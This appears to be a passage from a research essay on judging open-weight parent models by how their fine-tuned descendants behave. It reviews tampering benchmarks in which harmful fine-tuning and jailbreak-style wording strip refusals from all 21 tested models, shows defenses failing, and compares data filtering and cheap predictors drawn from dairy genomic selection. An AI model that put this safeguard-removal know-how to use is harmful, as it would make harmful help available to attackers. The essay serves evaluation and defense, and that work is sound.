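The cap is imprecise because the test had only 560 questions. A model that gets 45% right has a standard error of about 2 points, and the cap allows it to lose only 4.5, so some versions will pass or fail by luck. The cap also limits losses of general ability better than losses of specialized skill. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually did too, but scores on a test of biology research skills showed no such relationship.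 Loosening the cap to 20% raised the harmfulness scores further, especially for two of the Qwen3 models.

All 21 models had a worst harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective attack, which combined harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak-style wording, produced the highest score for 14 of them. It averaged 0.84 across models, and plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82. Shorter searches on two larger models gave no sign that size improves resistance. Under one attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions.

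Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two harmless attacks averaged 0.35 and the malicious ones 0.85. Even 0.35 overestimates the damage from a typical customer's fine-tune, because it is the average of the worst results from each 40-trial search.

### Comparing parents when all of them fail

The worst score barely separates parents when it is high for all of them. Among the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90. Such a narrow range is expected after hundreds of attempts on a scale that stops at 1, because a long enough search pushes every parent's worst score toward the top.

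Averaging over the attacks can show a larger difference between models than comparing their worst scores. The worst scores of Qwen3-4B and its raw version were 0.85 and 0.89, but their averages across the malicious attacks were 0.76 and 0.84. Hossain and colleagues also take the average to indicate how much an attacker would need to search. The average still isn't enough to compare parents of similar size, because the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights had averages between 0.82 and 0.85.

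The next table gives a second judge's scores, averaged across the malicious attacks. Higher scores are worse. This judge, a smaller model trained to reproduce the first judge's scores, gave lower scores than the first, with larger differences between models.

| Model | Raw | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
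| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, the instruction-trained version was less harmful than the base model at every size of Qwen3 and more harmful at every size of Llama 3. The pattern was the same under the first judge, though the difference was very small for the two larger Llama models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a developer's instruction-trained release resists tampering better or worse than its base model, and has to test both.

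The two patterns have different causes. After tampering, the instruction-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of harmful requests and the base version refused 9%, and the instruction-trained model's harmful replies were vaguer. The two Llama 8B models both refused 10% after tampering, but the instruction-trained one wrote slightly more specific and convincing replies. Instruction training seems to have made Llama more useful to an attacker without making its refusals easier to remove.

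Small models can also look misleadingly resistant because their answers are poor. The raw Qwen3-0.6B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the raw Qwen3-8B, but both models refused few requests (12% and 10%, respectively). Most of the gap in scores came from the poor quality of the small model's answers. Ranking parents by harmfulness alone could therefore favor an incompetent model.

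### What defenses claim and what testers find

Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues (2025), which found that papers on defenses against adversarial fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When independent testers attacked the same kinds of defenses, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

A defense may work only against the attack its designers had in mind. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses against a deliberately weak attack, then tested them against both that attack and the full one. Against the weak attack, a defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for the raw Llama-3-8B. Against the full attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82.

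A defense can also appear to work by damaging the model. TAR, one of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with the undefended model's 10%. But before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. The cap doesn't penalize this, because it compares each tampered model with its own starting point. A progeny test should therefore also report what the parent could do before the attacks.

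Counting training steps leaves out attacks that involve no training, which can take almost no effort even against a model that withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that such attacks can get past defenses built to withstand fine-tuning, and argues that attackers are likely to try them first because they are efficient. It proposes a training method that makes both kinds of attack less successful, and recommends testing every safeguard against both.

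### Putting effort into the score

One way to account for effort is to fix a level of harm and measure how hard it is to reach. Suppose that 5% of fine-tuning attempts on a hypothetical parent model, Ash, produce a model above a chosen harmfulness threshold and within the capability cap, compared with 0.5% for another parent, Birch.

| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success in 40 attempts | 87% | 18% |
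| Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | nearly 100% | 99% |
| Average number of attempts until the first success | 20 | 200 |
| Average cost at $50 per attempt | $1,000 | $10,000 |

An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed with either parent, so a test of that length would rate the two as equal, even though the first success takes ten times as many attempts on average with one as with the other. This calculation treats attempts as independent, and a guided search would succeed sooner on both.

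The trials in a TamperBench search could supply these numbers, although the main results give only the best version from each search. Every parent needs the same number of attempts and the same amount of compute. Reporting the harmfulness reached after, for example, 1, 10 and 40 attempts would show where two parents differ and where they converge. The fine-tune that wins the search also needs a retest on new prompts, as do the lowest scorers in any family. The evaluator should keep the tampered models private, because publishing them would spare attackers the work that the test is meant to measure.

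### Developers' own worst-case tests

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialized data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. Such an attacker could do a great deal of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

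The OpenAI researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The released model had scored zero on one set of biology questions with long written answers because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version stayed well below the experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

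The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. It matched or slightly beat other open-weight models on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models already available, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

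*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that the rival open models were not fine-tuned in the same way, so it underestimates what those models could do if misused. This error is cautious for a release decision, because it makes gpt-oss's added risk look larger than it is. In a ranking of parent models it would be a serious fault, equivalent to using a different panel for each parent.

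METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. Two that METR marked as urgent would apply to any progeny test with malicious recipes. They were to state the computing power, expertise and data the attacker is assumed to have, and to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented both.

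OpenAI did not publish the scores at which it would classify a model as highly dangerous, and told METR only that it had set thresholds internally in advance. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases the weights for others to build on.

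Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar test on its open-weight model Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists a fine-tuning study of worst-case capabilities alongside internal tests and tests by four outside organizations. The *Inkling Model Card* adds that testers used versions with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

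Both developers judged their models mainly by the risk they would add to what was already available. This standard becomes looser over time because each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Thinking Machines says that staying behind the most dangerous available models is important but not sufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. A progeny test would add a measure that doesn't depend on what competitors have released, such as the cost of reaching a fixed score.

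### Models that never learned the dangerous material

In OpenAI's test, part of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals, so the model already had some of the knowledge. A developer can try to keep a model from learning it by leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of them, they removed documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, from the training data. In the strictest version, they removed every document flagged by a keyword list, which was between 8% and 10% of the total. In another version, they ran a small classifier on part of the flagged text and kept what it rated harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

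The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did better than chance when they could see all the options together, perhaps because they had learned to exploit clues in how the options were written.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The results for unrelated text may matter more for a base model that is fine-tuned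 mostly by well-meaning customers.

The attacks were modest, though, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors that would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. O'Brien and colleagues ran each attack only four times, without a 40-trial search, and TamperBench left out models that rely on filtering. It is therefore unknown how well filtered models would withstand a long, well-funded search.

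Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones used it as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but every combination of defenses failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find such passages with a search engine may not gain much from the model.

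Removing smaller pieces of text may work better than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could reach the filtered model's medical ability with about one seven-thousandth of the pretraining computing, and the effect grew with model size. This figure measures how much the filter slows learning during pretraining, and an attacker who fine-tunes the finished model might face a much smaller obstacle. The filtered models also responded better to refusal training than the unfiltered one.

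Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving, and found that the two had similar biology scores. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, but it gives no sign that the halving helped.

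Developers of specialized biology models have also relied on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants) out of its training data. Other researchers later showed that fine-tuning on the excluded genomes can improve some dual-use abilities. They had no otherwise identical model trained without the filter, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability fine-tuning recovered. A progeny test of filtering therefore needs two base models that differ only in the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues had.

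### Separate family scores for refusal and knowledge

A single score can't show both whether a descendant refuses harmful requests and whether it could answer them accurately. Suppose a filtered parent's tampered fine-tunes comply with 95% of harmful biology requests but score 27% on a four-option knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%. An unfiltered parent's fine-tunes comply with 60% and score 70%. Judged by refusals alone, the filtered parent looks worse, although its fine-tunes can give an attacker almost no useful information about biology.

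The evaluator should report the family's lowest refusal rate for a given amount of effort and its highest knowledge score. Knowledge has to be tested after the refusals are removed, because otherwise a model that refuses to answer will appear not to know the answer, as gpt-oss did when it scored zero. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between a safety-trained model and a version trained only to be helpful the "safety gap". A parent with a wide gap relies heavily on refusals that an attacker can remove.

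An attacker can remove refusals without teaching the model anything about the dangerous subject, but restoring missing knowledge requires text that contains it. A panel that includes only attacks on refusals could therefore make a filtered parent look more secure than it is. Evaluators can test recovery without real weapons information, as O'Brien and colleagues did by using published science related to the dangerous material.

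Filtering one subject out of the training data doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. A parent trained without virology text can still write racist abuse or a convincing scam email, because any fluent model can. For such requests, refusal is the only safeguard inside the model. The refusal score therefore has to cover many kinds of harm, while the knowledge score applies only to the filtered subject.

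### If every parent fails with enough effort

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, offers a blunt objection to ranking parent models by how well their safeguards survive. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, he calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" and says users can bypass them. Steph Guerra, whose team at the research organization RAND tampered with several such models, calls removing the safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). TamperBench supports them both on refusal, since the refusal safeguards of all 21 models it tested failed under tampering.

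The reply is that making a model harder to corrupt still helps, even if no safeguard is permanent. Guerra doubts that developers will ever make models fully tamper-resistant, and notes that closed models aren't either. She recommends adding friction at every step toward an attack, including access to information, DNA and RNA orders, and early detection. Getting information from a model is only one small step toward a biological weapon. A parent model that takes ten times as much money or skill to corrupt would stop some people at that step, even if it wouldn't stop a government.

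For refusals, this reply is weaker than it sounds, because only one person has to remove them. Once someone uploads a fine-tune that doesn't refuse, anyone with enough storage can download it. Han and Takahashi found such models already available in public families. For a popular parent model, making refusals harder to remove may therefore help only until the first such upload.

Missing knowledge should stay missing for longer, since fewer people have the data, skill and money to restore it. But the same problem returns if one of them publishes the resulting model, as METR's imaginary start-up does. An evaluator with a limited budget would probably learn most from the harmless panel, where parents do seem to differ, and from a knowledge-recovery test on parents whose developers claim to have filtered their data. A long search for the least-refusing fine-tune of an undefended parent is likely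 to end with a model that complies with most requests, as it did 16 times in TamperBench.

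## Cheaper ways to predict how a parent's fine-tunes will behave

Even the harmless panel takes a lot of computing for ten parents. Twelve recipes with one seed each produce 120 fine-tunes, and trying three learning rates for each takes 360 training runs. The evaluator then has 130 models to test, counting the parents. Suppose each model answers 400 harmful requests, 400 harmless requests that sound dangerous, 200 honesty questions in two wordings each, and 400 capability questions. That is 1,600 replies per model and 208,000 in all, and a judge model must classify half of them as refusals or non-refusals. The larger panel proposed earlier, with three algorithms and two seeds, needs 720 fine-tunes for the same ten parents.

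Raw parents take more compute, because each fine-tune has to include instruction and safety training. Chang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to post-train one model with a billion weights. At that rate, 360 runs would take about 10,800 GPU-hours, or roughly 86,000 for models eight times as large if compute grows in proportion to size. A developer choosing among dozens of pretraining data mixes is unlikely to use this much compute on each one.

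### How dairy breeders stopped waiting for daughters

Dairy breeders faced the same problem, mainly because testing a bull took so long. They had to wait for him to mature, for his daughters to be born, and for those daughters to grow up and give milk. *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements* lists this wait, and the need to measure the main traits through daughters, among the reasons dairy cattle were the first livestock in which breeders used genomic selection.

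Genomic selection predicts an animal's breeding value from its DNA. Breeders read the DNA at many markers, positions where cattle commonly differ by a single letter. An early standard chip covered 54,001 of them. Meuwissen, Solberg and colleagues (2009), in *A fast algorithm for BayesB type of prediction of genome-wide estimates*, describe two steps:

1. Estimate the effect of each marker from animals that have both DNA readings and records.
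2. Add up those effects for a young animal that has only DNA readings.

For example, suppose each copy of one variant goes with 6 kilograms more milk among the tested bulls' daughters, and each copy of another with 2 kilograms less. A calf with two copies of the first and one of the second gets +10 kilograms from these two markers, and the breeder adds the other markers in the same way. There are usually far more markers than tested bulls, so the records alone can't determine every effect, and the method has to start from an assumption. BayesB assumes that many markers have no effect and that a few may have large ones.

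*A comparison of five methods to predict genomic breeding values* reports that an earlier simulation led by Meuwissen suggested genomic prediction could work even for animals without records of their own or from close relatives. The first official genomic evaluations for Holsteins and Jerseys in the United States came out in January 2009. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years most matings used bulls that had only a genomic evaluation.

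Genomic selection greatly shortened the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* cites figures for American Holsteins after five years of genomic selection: the interval fell from about 7 years to 3 for the fathers of bulls, and from about 7 to 5 for the fathers of cows. In France, where genomic evaluation also began in 2009, *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls of three breeds before and after it began.

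| Breed | Generation interval divided by | Rise in genetic gain per year | Implied change in gain per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 50% | −12% |
| Normande | 1.9 | 71% | −10% |
| Holstein | 2 | 33% | −34% |

The last column is the yearly gain multiplied by the generation interval. Each generation apparently improved less than before, but generations came so much faster that the breeds improved more each year. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* notes that predictions for young bulls are less accurate than progeny tests, which is one likely reason for the smaller gain per generation.

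Breeders still record the milk of bulls' daughters because the first step requires those records. DNA readings alone can't show which variants go with more milk. Farms already had a system for recording milk, so breeders could add genomic selection to it, and records from the daughters of today's young bulls are used for later estimates of marker effects.

An evaluator could do the same with models by finding cheap measurements that correlate with parent effects among parents already tested with a panel. But when few parents have been tested, the correlation is uncertain. If an evaluator tests ten parents and finds a correlation of 0.7 between a measurement and their parent effects, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. The evaluator will also have paid for all 120 fine-tunes by then, so the predictor can save money only from the eleventh parent onward.

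### Measurements taken at the end of pretraining

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt at such a predictor in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They trained 50 variants of a one-billion-weight model, changing the mixture of training text, the filtering, and the training objective. For example, some variants learned to predict the next word, while others learned to fill gaps in passages. They then fine-tuned every variant on eleven tasks, grouped into common sense, answering questions from supplied documents, and answering questions from memory.

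Across all 1,225 pairs of the 50 variants, the researchers checked how often a measurement taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which variant would do better afterward. They used two kinds of measurement. One was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and they calculated it for both next-word prediction and filling gaps. The other was the few-shot score, which is the model's score on a task when the prompt contains one or five solved examples.

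| Measurement of the raw variant | Common sense | From documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Gap-filling perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, common sense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, from documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time, so choosing the variant with the higher perplexity would have worked better. Zhang and colleagues did find perplexity useful for ranking raw models, but their models differed greatly in size, and larger models both predict text better and fine-tune better. The variants here were all the same size. Those trained to fill gaps probably predict the next word less well but fine-tune better, which would reverse the relationship.

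The raw model's score on a different task was sometimes a better predictor than its score on the task itself. For questions answered from memory, the few-shot score on the same questions picked the better variant only 47% of the time, while the score on questions answered from documents picked it 70% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine all five measurements. They used 30 variants for training and the other 20 for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The classifier was right for 75% of pairs on common sense, 73% on questions answered from documents and 75% on questions answered from memory. A classifier trained on one group of tasks was nearly as accurate on the others, at 71% to 73%.

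Accuracy was close to 50% for the fifth of variant pairs that differed least after fine-tuning and about 90% for the fifth that differed most. The best variant was always among the first seven or eight in the classifier's ranking. The classifier can therefore shorten a list of candidates, but it can't choose among the two or three best.

Setting up the classifier is also expensive, because it requires 330 fine-tunes, one for each of thirty variants on each of eleven tasks. The goal is to save money during pretraining, but the researchers took all their measurements at the end of it. They left open whether earlier checkpoints would work, which a developer would need to know to stop a bad run.

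### Filling in scores from relatives

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* predicts a model's scores using its recorded parents and descendants. The researchers, at the Japanese company NEC, arranged published test results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, marking right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Matrix factorization fills in the many empty cells. It gives every model *u* a short list *m*ᵤ of numbers and every question *i* a list *x*ᵢ of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and converts the total into a probability *ẑ* that the model answers correctly.

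The program chooses the lists that make the sum of four terms as small as possible:

- **Prediction error.** For a right answer, the penalty is −log *ẑ*, and for a wrong one it is −log(1 − *ẑ*). A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the model was right and 2.3 if it was wrong. The term is the average over all the filled cells.
- **Size.** The term λ₁(Σ‖*m*ᵤ‖² + Σ‖*x*ᵢ‖²) adds up the squares of all the numbers in the lists, which pulls them toward zero. Without it, a model with few results could get extreme values by luck.
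- **Similar questions.** The term λ₂ Σ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² covers pairs of questions with similar wording. The researchers linked each question to the 20 most similar ones.
- **Lineage.** The term λ₃ Σ‖*m*ᵤ − *m*ᵥ‖² covers pairs of models in which one is a fine-tune or merge of the other. If a parent's list is (1.0, 0.5) and its fine-tune's is (0.8, 0.1), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.16, or 0.2, and the penalty is 0.2 × λ₃.

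The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each term counts, and the researchers chose them by trying many values on a separate set of models.

The lineage term matters most for a fine-tune that nobody has tested yet, because the prediction error doesn't involve that model and only the size and lineage terms affect its list. The sum is smallest when the list equals the average of its relatives' lists multiplied by *d*/(*d* + *k*), where *d* is the number of directly linked relatives and *k* is λ₁/λ₃. This has the same form as the breeders' weight *n*/(*n* + *k*). With values of λ₁ and λ₃ that the researchers tried, *k* is 0.1, so a fine-tune whose only linked relative is its parent gets the parent's list multiplied by about 0.91.

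The formula gives all untested fine-tunes of one parent the same prediction, even if one was trained on contracts and another on role-play, because none of its four terms describes the fine-tuning data. The method can still save evaluation runs. The researchers found that it predicted as well from 50 to 100 answered questions per model as other methods did from 500 or more.

In a test on 18 descendants of Qwen2.5-7B, half of them merges, the predicted and actual overall scores had a correlation of 0.72. A neural network that used only general facts about each model and task reached 0.46, and averaging the relatives' scores reached 0.37. With so few models, the 95% interval for the best result runs from about 0.38 to 0.89, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. In a larger test on 200 models of many kinds, the correlation was 0.58, hardly better than the 0.52 from averaging. Within the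 Qwen family, the method had also predicted instruction following better than averaging did (0.70 against 0.18), but both reached 0.37 in the larger test.

It is unclear how much the lineage term contributes, because neither test included a version of the method without it. The researchers varied λ₃ from a billionth to a thousandth, and accuracy on single questions hardly changed. They take this as a sign that lineage information is robust, but it could also mean that the other three terms account for most of the accuracy.

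### Lineage links compared with pedigrees

Breeders use pedigrees in a similar way. In Henderson's equations for best linear unbiased prediction, the matrix *G*⁻¹ penalizes estimates that differ too much between relatives, as the lineage term does. *Genetic prediction of complex traits* explains that the relatedness coefficients come from theory, so a father and daughter have a coefficient of one half for every trait.

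The NEC method gives every link a strength of 1, so it treats a fine-tune trained for an hour on a few thousand examples as being as close to its parent as one trained for weeks. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. An evaluator could estimate better strengths, for example from the distance between the two models' weights.

Another difference, which matters more for safety, is that breeders estimate heritability separately for each trait, so they give relatives' records more weight for milk yield than for cell count. The NEC method gives each model one list for all questions, so it assumes that a fine-tune resembles its parent equally on all of them. If its estimate of how closely relatives resemble each other came mostly from science and mathematics questions, it would probably greatly overestimate how well refusals survive fine-tuning.

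*Genetic prediction of complex traits* also describes models that combine genetic markers with pedigrees. A similar model for AI would combine lineage links with measurements of each parent that take little compute, but nobody seems to have built one.

### Family trees from what models write

Lineage methods require knowing each model's parent, which many uploaders don't record. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) reconstruct family trees from models' outputs, using a method from population genetics that compares groups of animals or people. They had each model continue 128 short fragments of mathematical text, cut off mid-sentence, 32 times each. They kept only the first four characters of each continuation because models divide words into tokens differently.

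Suppose model A continues a fragment with "Prop" in 24 of 32 tries and "The " in the other 8, while model B writes "Prop" 16 times and "In t" 16 times. The similarity between them is the sum of the products of matching shares, divided by a number that makes the similarity of two identical models equal to 1:

*S* = (0.75 × 0.5) / √((0.75² + 0.25²) × (0.5² + 0.5²)) = 0.67

The distance is −log *S*, or 0.40. The real calculation sums the products over all 128 fragments before dividing. A standard algorithm from genetics then builds a tree by joining the closest models first.

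For five descendants of Mistral 7B, the tree matched the documented history. When fragments of code replaced the mathematics, it had the right branches but the wrong starting point. The method works badly for models available only through a chat service, because the hidden text the service adds to each prompt stops them from continuing the same fragments.

Yax and colleagues also used these similarities to predict benchmark scores. They compressed each model's similarities to the others into 15 numbers, fitted a formula to about 100 models with known scores, and tested it on model families left out of the fitting. The average correlation was 0.68. The method takes 4,096 short queries per model, about a tenth as much text as running MMLU alone.

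*LLM DNA*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, compares whole replies. Each model answers 600 prompts, another model converts every reply into a list of numbers, and a random projection compresses the result to 128 numbers per model. In a test on about 33 pairs, *LLM DNA* reports a 0.98 to 0.99 chance of scoring a related pair above an unrelated one, compared with 0.79 for the four-character method. Among models that use the same tokens, which are harder to tell apart, the chance was 0.93 to 0.96.

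But the distance is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning has changed a model. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten mathematics examples moved it 0.69 from its starting point, and training it on 10,000 moved it only 0.80. Part of the 0.69 may be random variation in the replies, since the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.7.

### Refusal and honesty

| Method | Needed from a new model | Needed from other models | Tested on |
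|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of Zeng and colleagues | Perplexity and few-shot scores | Fine-tuning results for about 30 variants | Capability |
| Lineage method of *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* | A recorded parent, or 50 to 100 answers | Relatives' answers | Capability, instruction following |
| Family trees of Yax and colleagues | 4,096 short continuations | Scores of about 100 models | Capability, truthfulness |
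| *LLM DNA* | Replies to 600 prompts | Known related pairs | Relatedness, choosing a model for each question |

None of these methods has a published test on refusal. The closest evidence on honesty comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 with mathematical fragments and 0.58 with code, lower than for most of the capability tests.

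The correlations within families are more relevant because they come closer to comparing fine-tunes of the same parent. Within the Mistral family, 14 models that are mostly fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, the correlation for TruthfulQA was about 0.1 with either kind of fragment. For MMLU it was 0.90 with mathematics and 0.49 with code. Within the Qwen family the TruthfulQA correlation was higher, at 0.79 and 0.68, but those models range from half a billion to 72 billion weights, so the correlation may only reflect their size. TruthfulQA also doesn't test whether a model keeps to its own answer, because a model that sincerely repeats a common mistake fails it.

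To predict the fine-tunes' refusal rates with little compute, an evaluator is therefore left with the parent's own refusal rate and perhaps a panel of only two or three fine-tuning recipes.

### A parent trained in a new way

Marker effects estimated on tested bulls apply to a young bull because he carries the same genes in a new combination. A new AI model may differ from every tested parent in ways that no earlier measurement covers, because its developer may have filtered the pretraining data, changed the training objective or added a defense against tampering. The reversal of perplexity is an example of this problem. An evaluator who had calibrated perplexity on next-word models of many sizes, and then used it to choose between pairs of these 50 variants, would have picked the worse one about two times in three.

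Random splits don't reveal this problem. Zeng and colleagues drew their test variants at random from the same 50, so the classifier had usually been trained on other variants with the same objective. Yax and colleagues left out whole families, which is a fairer test. For a safety predictor, the evaluator should leave out all the parents from one developer or one training method at a time, because the next parent will often come from a new developer or use a new training method. Lu and colleagues' six branches, which looked interchangeable until the further training, would make a hard test.

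A predictor can still be useful if the evaluator checks it against a few fine-tunes of each new parent. The estimate then starts from the predicted parent effect instead of the average of all parents, and moves toward the measured average of that parent's fine-tunes as they accumulate. With the earlier variances of 16 between parents and 64 within families, a predictor with a reliability of 0.5 explains half the variance between parents. That leaves 8, so *k* rises from 4 to 64/8 = 8. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 then takes eight fine-tunes per parent, instead of twelve without the predictor.

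The predictor therefore replaces four fine-tunes per parent. If the evaluator ran a twelve-recipe panel on thirty parents only to calibrate the predictor, using it on ninety new parents would save as many fine-tunes as the 360 used for calibration. It would break even sooner if those thirty parents needed testing anyway. A predictor with a reliability of 0.8 would be as informative as sixteen fine-tunes, and for a target reliability of 0.75 it would replace the panel completely.

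Suppose the predictor gives a new parent +6, but the parent's first four fine-tunes average −2. The measured average gets a weight of 4/(4 + 8), or one third, and the prediction gets the other two thirds, so the estimate is +3.3. Without the predictor, it would have been −1. If this parent is unlike the ones used for calibration, the predictor has made the estimate worse.

A large gap between the prediction and the average of four fine-tunes is some warning that the prediction may not suit the parent. For a parent of the usual kind, this gap has a standard deviation of √(8 + 64/4), or 4.9 points. A gap of 8 points is therefore not unusual, but only one such parent in twenty should have a gap of more than about 10. Above that, the safest course is to ignore the prediction and run the whole panel.
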